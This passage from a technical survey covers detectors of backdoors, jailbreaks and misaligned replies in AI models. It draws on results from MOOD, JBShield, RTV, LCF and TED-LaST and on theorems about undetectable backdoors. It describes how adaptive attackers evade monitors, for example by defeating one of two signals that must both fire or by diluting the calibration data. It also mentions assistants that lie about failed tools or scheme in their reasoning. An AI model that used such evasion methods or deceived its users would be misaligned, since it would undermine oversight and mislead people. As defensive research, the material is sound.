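No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A simplified layer with 4,096 independent activations, each with a variance of 1, shows why. An S of 0.01 adds about 41 to a Bob prompt's squared distance from the Alice mean, but the squared distances of Alice prompts have a standard deviation of about 90, so the AUROC is only about 0.63. An S of 0.1 adds about 410, which raises the AUROC above 0.99. An operator can't calculate S in advance because that requires examples of the anomaly.

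Switching to another activation-based score adds little information. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for a sparse-autoencoder score. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations did not improve detection.

### Comparing answers by disturbing the weights

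A more recent method, from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), uses losses instead of activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of a model's weights and records each copy's loss on the original model's answer. If two answers depend on the same parts of the network, the same alterations should raise both losses or lower both. The detector correlates a new input's losses with those of each trusted example and flags the input if the average correlation is low.

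Here are made-up losses for four altered copies:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Normal input | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Anomaly | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The normal input and the anomaly have similar losses on average, but only the normal input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted example.

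Keenan and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with a backdoor that activated whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. This trigger has no fixed wording, so the model has to infer the person's job. The method's AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for TED, the best of the activation-based methods. When the trigger was a fixed phrase and the backdoor was fully trained, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.943 and the new method reached 1.000. However, these backdoors were planted, and a failure that arises on its own may share more of its mechanism with normal answers.

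The method also takes much more computation than measuring a distance. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation monitor to select suspicious inputs and their own method to check them. This would work for the fixed phrase but not for the biography backdoor. The Mahalanobis distance ranks that backdoor's inputs barely better than chance, so the first stage would have to send nearly every input to the second.

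### Failures left out of a guard model's training

A commercial guard model has probably trained on most of the failures that researchers know about, which makes it hard to test on unforeseen ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by training their own guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), provides 85,164 training conversations labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The test covers seven kinds of failure that are excluded from the training data. In one test conversation, a tool returns an error when the assistant tries to create a music playlist, but the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready.

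They combined the guard model with two anomaly detectors. The first uses a conversation's Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations, computed from the guard model's last-layer activations at the last token. The second uses perplexity, which is high when a language model gives low probability to the words that come next. They fine-tuned a separate language model on safe conversations and averaged its perplexity over all the tokens in a conversation.

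Neither detector examines the activations of the model that wrote the reply, so MOOD tests whether a finished conversation looks unfamiliar. This is simpler than testing whether the reply had an unusual cause.

The guard model's scores are much smaller numbers than Mahalanobis distances, which typically range from 50 to 100. The combined score therefore gives the anomaly score a weight λ:

combined score = guard score + λ · anomaly score

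Suppose λ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 4. An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets a combined score of 2. An unfamiliar failure with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 90 gets 7, so the monitor flags it even though the guard model rated it safe. But if the guard model had given that failure a score of −8, the total would be 1 and the monitor would miss it, because a confident mistake by the guard model can cancel a large distance. Separate thresholds for the two scores would avoid this, but each would add its own false alarms.

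Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on the kinds of harm in the training data. With a larger λ, safe but slightly unusual conversations would raise the threshold, and the monitor would start to miss harm that the guard model already detected. Choosing λ this way requires no examples of the seven held-out failures.

The table gives recall for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in the training data. For the last column, Feng and colleagues trained a new guard model for each row and added the other six kinds of failure to its training data.

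| Failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity | Guard model trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming in written reasoning | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
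| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Steering the user towards harm | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Average including familiar kinds of harm | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% | not reported |

The last row gives Feng and colleagues' own averages, which also count unsafe conversations of the kinds in the training data. The first three monitors caught about 91% of those conversations. Feng and colleagues calculate average recall for other monitors the same way.

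The anomaly detectors helped most with jailbreaks, where recall rose by nearly 24 percentage points. Recall was also high for steering users towards harm, but this result calls for some caution because a language-model judge flagged similar conversations in 7.8% of the guard model's training data. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to errors by the judge.

Tool deception and insecure code stayed almost undetected. Perplexity detects tool deception poorly because only a few words in a long conversation are unusual, and averaging over every token dilutes them. Flattery is easier to detect because it fills the whole reply. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen2.5 guard model. They found that adding the Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains on tool deception and insecure code, which lay far from the line between familiar safe and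 unsafe conversations. But a large relative gain can be small in absolute terms when recall starts near zero. On that model, recall for insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%. A guard model can also represent conversations similarly if its training gave it no reason to distinguish them.

The benefit shrank at a stricter threshold. When the monitor could flag only 0.5% of safe conversations, average recall was 33.7% for the guard model alone and 35.5% with both detectors. This matters because rare failures call for a strict threshold. The benchmark has only 2,160 safe test conversations, so about 11 of them determine the stricter threshold.

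### Ensembles, larger models and broader training

Feng and colleagues tried several other ways to improve recall. In one, they ran an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest score, aiming to exploit disagreement among the models about unfamiliar conversations. Average recall was 37.1%, slightly worse than with a single guard model. The five models' scores were highly correlated, so they mostly missed the same failures.

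They also prompted an instruction-following model without special safety training to rate how well each conversation complied with a set of written principles. Its average recall was only 18.2% because it occasionally gave safe conversations very poor ratings, which pushed the threshold to a level that few failures crossed. The same model's rating of its own uncertainty was more useful, raising recall from 38.8% to 41.2% when combined with the guard model.

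Adding anomaly detectors to a small guard model can sometimes replace using a larger one. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7% recall, compared with 36.0% for a guard model that had about 20 times as many parameters but no detectors. The saving in computation is smaller than the difference in parameters suggests, because the perplexity detector needs its own language model. On Gemma 2 27B, however, adding both detectors raised recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%, while the Mahalanobis distance alone reached 43.0%.

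Broader training data gave the highest average over the seven failures, but much of that gain depended on similarities between the failures. For example, training on one of the two kinds of tool deception helps a guard model detect the other. To separate this effect from the benefit of variety, Feng and colleagues trained six guard models for each failure, adding one of the other six failures to each model's training data, and counted a conversation as detected if any of the six models flagged it. Detection averaged 47.0% by this measure, compared with 51.8% for one guard model trained on all six other failures. They conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably.

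Their comparison probably understates the benefit of broader training, because the six guard models could each flag 1% of safe conversations, and so up to 6% together, while the single guard model was limited to 1%. Still, broader training hardly improved the detection of insecure code, and the broadly trained model did worse than the anomaly detectors on jailbreaks. A developer has good reason to use both the broadly trained model and anomaly detectors, although Feng and colleagues didn't test that combination.

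### Twenty harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis version caught only 1.8% of insecure code, so a change of language affected its score far more than a security flaw did.

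Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector reduced its false-alarm rate to 7.6%. Its average recall, including on familiar kinds of harm, stayed at 44.8%.

A simplified calculation shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose a detector is fitted to 20,000 English conversations, which have a typical distance of 60 (3,600 squared), and that switching to Swahili shifts a conversation along one direction in which English conversations hardly vary. If this shift adds 6,400 to the squared distance, the total distance is 100. Refitting the detector with 20 Swahili conversations added makes the variance in that direction 7.4 times as large, even though they are only 0.1% of the data, because they lie so far from the rest. The shift then adds only about 865 to the squared distance, and the total distance falls to 67. In general, a group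 that makes up a share ε of the normal data can add no more than about 1/ε to its own squared distance, however far it lies from the rest.

The same change can hide harmful conversations. If harmful content shifts a Swahili conversation's activations in some other direction and adds 3,000 to its squared distance, its distance is still 86 and it stands out. If the harmful content doesn't change the activations, the distance is 67, the same as for a harmless Swahili conversation. Before the update, the monitor would probably have flagged the conversation just for being in Swahili. A Gaussian is also symmetrical, so a conversation equally far from the mean in the opposite direction becomes less suspicious too, even if it has nothing to do with Swahili.

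After the update, detecting harmful Swahili depends largely on the guard model. Its lack of false alarms on Swahili may mean that it can tell harmful Swahili from harmless Swahili, or that it rates everything in Swahili as safe. Feng and colleagues tested no harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged average recall can't show which explanation is right.

The risk grows if a reviewer adds harmful conversations to the normal data by mistake. If one kind of attack made up 5% of those data, being that kind of attack could add only about 20 to an input's squared distance, too little to notice. Keenan and colleagues' method should be less sensitive to this mistake. If an input shares a mechanism with 5% of the trusted examples and is uncorrelated with the rest, its average correlation with the trusted examples is at most 0.05, which is still low. In their tests, detection declined only gradually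 as the share of trusted examples containing the backdoor's trigger rose to 5%.

A developer can check an update by translating known harmful conversations into Swahili and measuring recall on them before and after the update. MOOD includes 784 unsafe conversations of familiar kinds that would work for this test. If recall falls, the developer should train the guard model on both safe and unsafe Swahili conversations before the anomaly detector starts classifying Swahili as normal.

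## Testing detectors against attackers who know them

Attackers can change their inputs after a developer updates a detector, whereas a test set of translated harmful conversations stays the same. Someone who knows how the detector computes its score can prepare many versions of an attack and use only those that score below the threshold. The detector's recall on earlier attacks is then a poor predictor of its recall on new ones.

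Suppose a detector catches 95% of the jailbreaks in a test set, and each new version of a jailbreak has an independent 5% chance of getting past it. An attacker who tries 50 versions has a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Trying them all on the operator's service would set off dozens of alarms, and the operator could block the account. But an attacker with a copy of the model and the detector can try them in private and send only one that passes.

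### What a fair test specifies

Researchers running an adaptive test have to state what the attacker knows. In Derya and Sunar's tests of JBShield and Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the attacker has the model's weights and activations and the detector's statistics and threshold. The attacker can change only the prompt, not the model or the calibration set. Few chatbot users know this much, so these tests are close to the worst case for attacks that change only the prompt.

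The attack also has to achieve its aim. Derya and Sunar count a success only if the detector passes the prompt and a separate judge rates the model's reply as unsafe. Using either condition alone would be misleading. In one of their preliminary attacks, all 100 prompts evaded JBShield but none produced a harmful reply. Another attack weakened the model's refusals, but JBShield flagged more than 90% of the prompts, and only 6% succeeded. Zhang and colleagues similarly excluded two attacks from their BARBIE results for larger datasets because the backdoors did not work there.

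Finally, evaluators should report how much effort the attacker put in and how often the attack succeeded. A detector that can't stop every attack may still make attacks too much work for most people.

### Backdoors made to blend in

Many backdoor detectors rely on latent separability, but Qi, Xie and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023) that backdoor attacks do not always produce it.

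BARBIE judges a finished model by how strongly one class's representations dominate another's. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, ran adaptive tests in which the attacker controlled the whole training process, and they tried two ways of disguising the poisoned inputs' representations. On four datasets, BARBIE flagged at least 99.69% of the backdoored models, with false positive rates between 0.29% and 3.65%. These attacks targeted latent separability in general rather than BARBIE's own scores, so an attacker who targeted those scores might do better.

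BARBIE was less reliable on self-supervised encoders, which are networks that are trained without labels and that other developers reuse for their own tasks. It flagged 98% or 99% of the models with an ordinary backdoor, depending on the task. With a backdoor designed to make poisoned inputs resemble clean ones, it flagged 74% or 86%. The false positive rate was about 6% throughout.

An attacker might also interfere with the clean models that BARBIE uses for comparison, for example by uploading backdoored models to the collection they come from. When 5% of the comparison models had backdoors, BARBIE still detected more than 90% of backdoored models in most tests, but only 77% in the worst.

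TED-LaST screens single inputs by following their nearest neighbours through the layers. Mo and colleagues tested it on two adaptive backdoor attacks from Qi and colleagues. The table gives its recall on these attacks and, for comparison, on the ordinary attack, calculated from the reported precision and F1 scores.

| Detector | Ordinary attack, CIFAR-10 | First adaptive attack, CIFAR-10 | Second adaptive attack, CIFAR-10 | First adaptive attack, GTSRB | Second adaptive attack, GTSRB |
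|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 99% | 4% | 1% | 7% | 4% |
| SCAn | 80% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 36% |
| TED | 91% | 57% | 70% | 96% | 45% |
| TED-LaST | 99% | 93% | 91% | 97% | nearly 100% |

STRIP looks as good as TED-LaST on the ordinary attack but is nearly useless against the adaptive attacks. TED, the earlier version of TED-LaST, did better against them, but its performance was uneven. *TED++* attributes such failures to poisoned inputs drifting away from the region a class normally occupies and returning to it in later layers, a detour that neighbour ranks can fail to show.

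Mo and colleagues also built stronger attacks by combining several ways of hiding a backdoor. TED-LaST's recall fell to about 80% in the worst case on CIFAR-10 and 81% on ImageNet100. In the worst CIFAR-10 case, hiding the backdoor also reduced the trigger's success rate from 99.8% to 78%. If TED-LaST misses working and failing triggers equally often, about 16% of triggered images would succeed and go undetected, compared with about 1% for the ordinary attack. On GTSRB, the hidden triggers worked every time, but TED-LaST still caught at least 97% of them.

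These results are encouraging, but they have the same gap as BARBIE's. The attacks targeted latent separability and the kind of evidence that TED uses, not the score that TED-LaST computes.

### Attacks on the language-model detectors

Min and colleagues tested Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) against attackers who targeted its score. The attacker knows the whole procedure and plants the backdoor, with varying amounts of pressure during training to keep it hidden from LCF. The first figure in each table cell is the share of triggered prompts that LCF let through, and the second is the share for the version that monitors only one layer.

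| Pressure to stay hidden | One-word trigger | Contextual phrase | Instruction-like phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Mild | 0% / 27.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Strong | 15.5% / 97% | 2% / 98.5% | 0% / 35% |
| Strongest | 16.5% / 90% | 4% / 97% | 76.5% / 100% |

Because the figures for two of the triggers hardly rise in the last row, Min and colleagues suggest that each attack has a natural limit, beyond which the backdoor would stop working reliably. This is hard to accept because the third trigger's share rose from 0% to 76.5% in the same step. If testing had stopped one step earlier, that trigger would have seemed the easiest of the three to catch.

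The 76.5% figure may overstate the danger, because Min and colleagues count an attack as successful if it passes the detector, even if the triggered prompt no longer makes the model misbehave. But LCF's threshold is set for a target false positive rate of 10%, and an operator who needed a lower rate would let more attacks through. The adaptive tests covered one model, Llama-3-8B, and one planted behaviour, and did not include jailbreaks or prompt injections.

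JBShield illustrates how much a detector's measured robustness depends on the quality of the adaptive attack. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for attackers who tried to evade it, but according to Derya and Sunar, the developers did not describe the attack in detail or release its code. Derya and Sunar designed their own attack on the same model, Llama-3-8B. Its success rate averaged 46.2% over five configurations and reached 53.4% in the best one. The 53.4% figure counts only the 88 requests out of 100 for which the attack produced a candidate prompt, so it corresponds to 47 successes per 100 requests.

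Refitting JBShield with calibration sets of five different sizes didn't help; the attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. JBShield's second component adjusts the model's activations to make a harmful reply less likely. With this switched on, the best result in the main test was 30.7%.

The weakness is JBShield's decision rule, which flags a prompt only if two signals both cross their thresholds, so an attacker needs to defeat only one. The rule makes sense when nobody is trying to evade it, because it reduces false positives. If each signal had a 5% false positive rate and the two were independent, both would cross their thresholds on only 0.25% of harmless prompts. Flagging a prompt when either signal crosses its threshold would force the attacker to defeat both, but would also flag 9.75% of harmless prompts.

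Derya and Sunar developed RTV in response. At a 5% false positive rate, RTV caught all 164 of the prompts made to evade JBShield. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 81% of them, although they were not designed to evade RTV. Derya and Sunar then ran two attacks aimed at RTV, each on 100 requests. One succeeded on 4% and the other on 7%. With only 100 requests, a 7% result is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%.

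The more successful attack averaged 13 times as many steps per request as the attack on JBShield. The test stopped every attempt at about 15 times the JBShield attack's average, so the measured ratio could not have exceeded about 15 however strong RTV was. Most attempts reached or came close to this limit, and an attacker allowed more steps might have succeeded more often. Successful attempts took only about five times as many steps as the JBShield attack, so an attacker who dropped difficult requests early would need far fewer steps than the 13-fold average suggests.

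RTV can miss more than 7% of attacks. In the ordinary tests, it missed 42% of the prompts from PAIR, although PAIR doesn't try to target the detector. The 42% counts prompts whether or not they drew a harmful reply, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7%, but an operator should worry about PAIR first. Derya and Sunar also cite experiments by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers defeated Mahalanobis detectors that used thousands of raw activations. Those attackers could alter the numerical vectors that a model receives in place of words, which a person typing a prompt can't do. RTV has not been tested against an attacker with that access.

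### Does monitoring several layers help?

Both teams attribute their results in large part to monitoring several layers. They reason that an attacker may be able to hide a disturbance at one layer but has less control over its effect on later layers.

The LCF experiment is the best evidence for this. The full and single-layer versions use the same kind of measurement and were tested on the same backdoors. In the nine cells with some pressure, the single-layer version did worse in seven and equally well in two. The attacker targeted the all-layer score, so attacking the single layer directly could well have done even more damage. But Min and colleagues tested the single-layer version on only one layer, the third from the end. On Llama-3, the best layer for detecting a backdoor was more often in the middle third of the network, and a detector there might have resisted longer.

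The comparison between RTV and JBShield is harder to interpret because they differ in more than the number of layers. RTV also uses five tokens instead of one, measures a different signal and applies a different decision rule. Derya and Sunar did not run an adaptive attack on a one-layer version of RTV. Their other explanation for RTV's resistance is that a jailbreak has to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, which is the signal RTV measures. An attacker therefore can't succeed without changing the signal that must stay the same to avoid detection, and this conflict could protect a detector that used only one layer.

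The backdoor detectors for images don't fit the claim well. TED follows an input through every layer, yet its recall fell as low as 45%. BARBIE examines the network at a single point and flagged nearly every backdoored model, though the attackers it was tested against did not target its scores. What a detector measures at each layer seems to matter at least as much as how many layers it uses.

The claim for language models rests on five adaptive attacks, three against LCF and two against RTV, all on Llama-3-8B. One of the five got most of its prompts past the detector. Operators therefore have some reason to choose the detector that reads more layers when two are otherwise similar, but the extra layers don't guarantee that it will resist an attack.

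### Why detection may be no easier than classification

Mathematical results can show whether a claim of robustness is plausible before anyone designs an attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, apart from computing time, detecting adversarial images, which have been slightly altered, is almost as hard as classifying them correctly. Researchers had long assumed that detection was easier.

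Take a detector that is robust to changes of size 8. It labels a clean picture correctly, and for every altered version within a distance of 8 it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. This detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes of size 4:

1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it accepts the picture, use its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within a distance of 4 for a picture that it accepts, and use that label.

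The search always finds a picture the detector accepts, because the clean original is at most 4 away and the detector accepts it. Every picture in the search area is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so any that the detector accepts has the correct label.

The argument comes from error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. For images, the argument also works in reverse, from correction to detection. A classifier robust to changes of size 4 can be turned into a detector robust to changes of size 8. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any image within a distance of 4.

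This gives a simple check. If a paper claims 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a detector when each pixel value can change by up to 8 steps out of 255, that implies a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4 steps. When Tramèr wrote, the best such classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

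The check can't disprove a claim, because searching every nearby picture would take an impractical amount of computation. A practical detector could therefore exist where no practical classifier does. Tramèr replies that robustness appears to be limited more by data than by computation, and the conversion needs no extra data. The theorem also covers only small changes that leave the correct label the same. Jailbreaks and backdoor triggers don't have to be small, so the check doesn't apply to most of the detectors in the previous sections.

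### When a backdoor can be caught

For backdoors, some theorems favor the attacker and others favor the defender. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test of the classifier's answers will reveal. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which follows if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but no one has proved it.

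The result assumes that the defender can only send inputs and read the answers. A detector that reads activations has more information, and the paper notes that this backdoor is not obviously hidden from someone who can inspect the network. It leaves open whether natural training procedures allow backdoors that stay hidden under such inspection and that outsiders can't copy. The theorem also assumes that the defender must judge the model without seeing the trigger. An operator who screens inputs has an advantage, because the trigger must appear in an input before it can do any harm.

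Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this second situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a clean function that labels each input 0 or 1.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from the source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that changes the trigger's label but agrees with the clean function on all except a share ε of inputs.
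4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the function in full and see how it labels other random inputs. The attacker may alter the function in any way that satisfies step 3, which allows far more than poisoning some training data.

The random draw in step 2 is essential. Suppose that every function in the game labels exactly one input 1 and all others 0. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose a clean function that labels the trigger 1, then create the backdoored function by moving the 1 to a random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that labels one input 1, together with an unrelated input labelled 0, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

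With a random trigger and unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning depends on the product d·ε. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the allowed functions can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the functions are. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed chance of winning is

1 − (a constant) · d · ε

or 50% if that is higher, with the constant staying within fixed bounds as d grows.

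The defence predicts what an input's label should be from the labels of other inputs, and flags the input if the function's own label disagrees. Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. From about 32,000 random examples, a suitable learning method predicts a new label with an error of at most 1,000/32,000, or about 3%. The chance that those examples include a changed input is also about 3%. Repeating the process with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes the decision more reliable.

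A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to detect in this game, because it leaves more of the function intact as evidence. If the same backdoor changed one input in a thousand, d·ε would be 1, and the guarantee could be no better than random guessing.

The results change when the defender's computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once, so defending is easier than learning. But under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all moderately sized circuits, and therefore none works for all neural networks, since they can imitate such circuits. Networks produced by ordinary training may have enough structure to be easier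 to defend, but the theorems don't show whether they do.

Real attackers also choose their own triggers, which the game's rules don't allow. The positive results show that detecting a backdoor at runtime is possible in principle, but they don't guarantee that LCF, TED-LaST or any other existing detector will work.

### A checklist for robustness claims

- Did the attacker know the detector's method, statistics and threshold? If not, the result may depend on secrecy.
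- Did the attack target this detector's own score? Attacks designed for an older detector are an easier test.
- Did the attack still achieve its aim after evading the detector? Check whether the success rate counts all attempts or only those that produced a usable attack.
- Did success level off as the attacker spent more effort, or did the test stop first? A single jump, like LCF's from 0% to 76.5%, is enough to make an earlier stopping point misleading.
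- What was the false positive rate? Robustness at 5% or 10% may disappear at the rate an operator can afford.
- Does any ordinary attack do better than the adaptive one? If so, the ordinary attack sets the limit on what the detector can promise.
- How many attacks, models and calibration sets did the test cover? Even no successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.
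- For small changes to images, would the claim imply a classifier far better than any known at half the distance?
- Has anyone other than the detector's developers tried to break it, with enough detail published for others to repeat the attempt?
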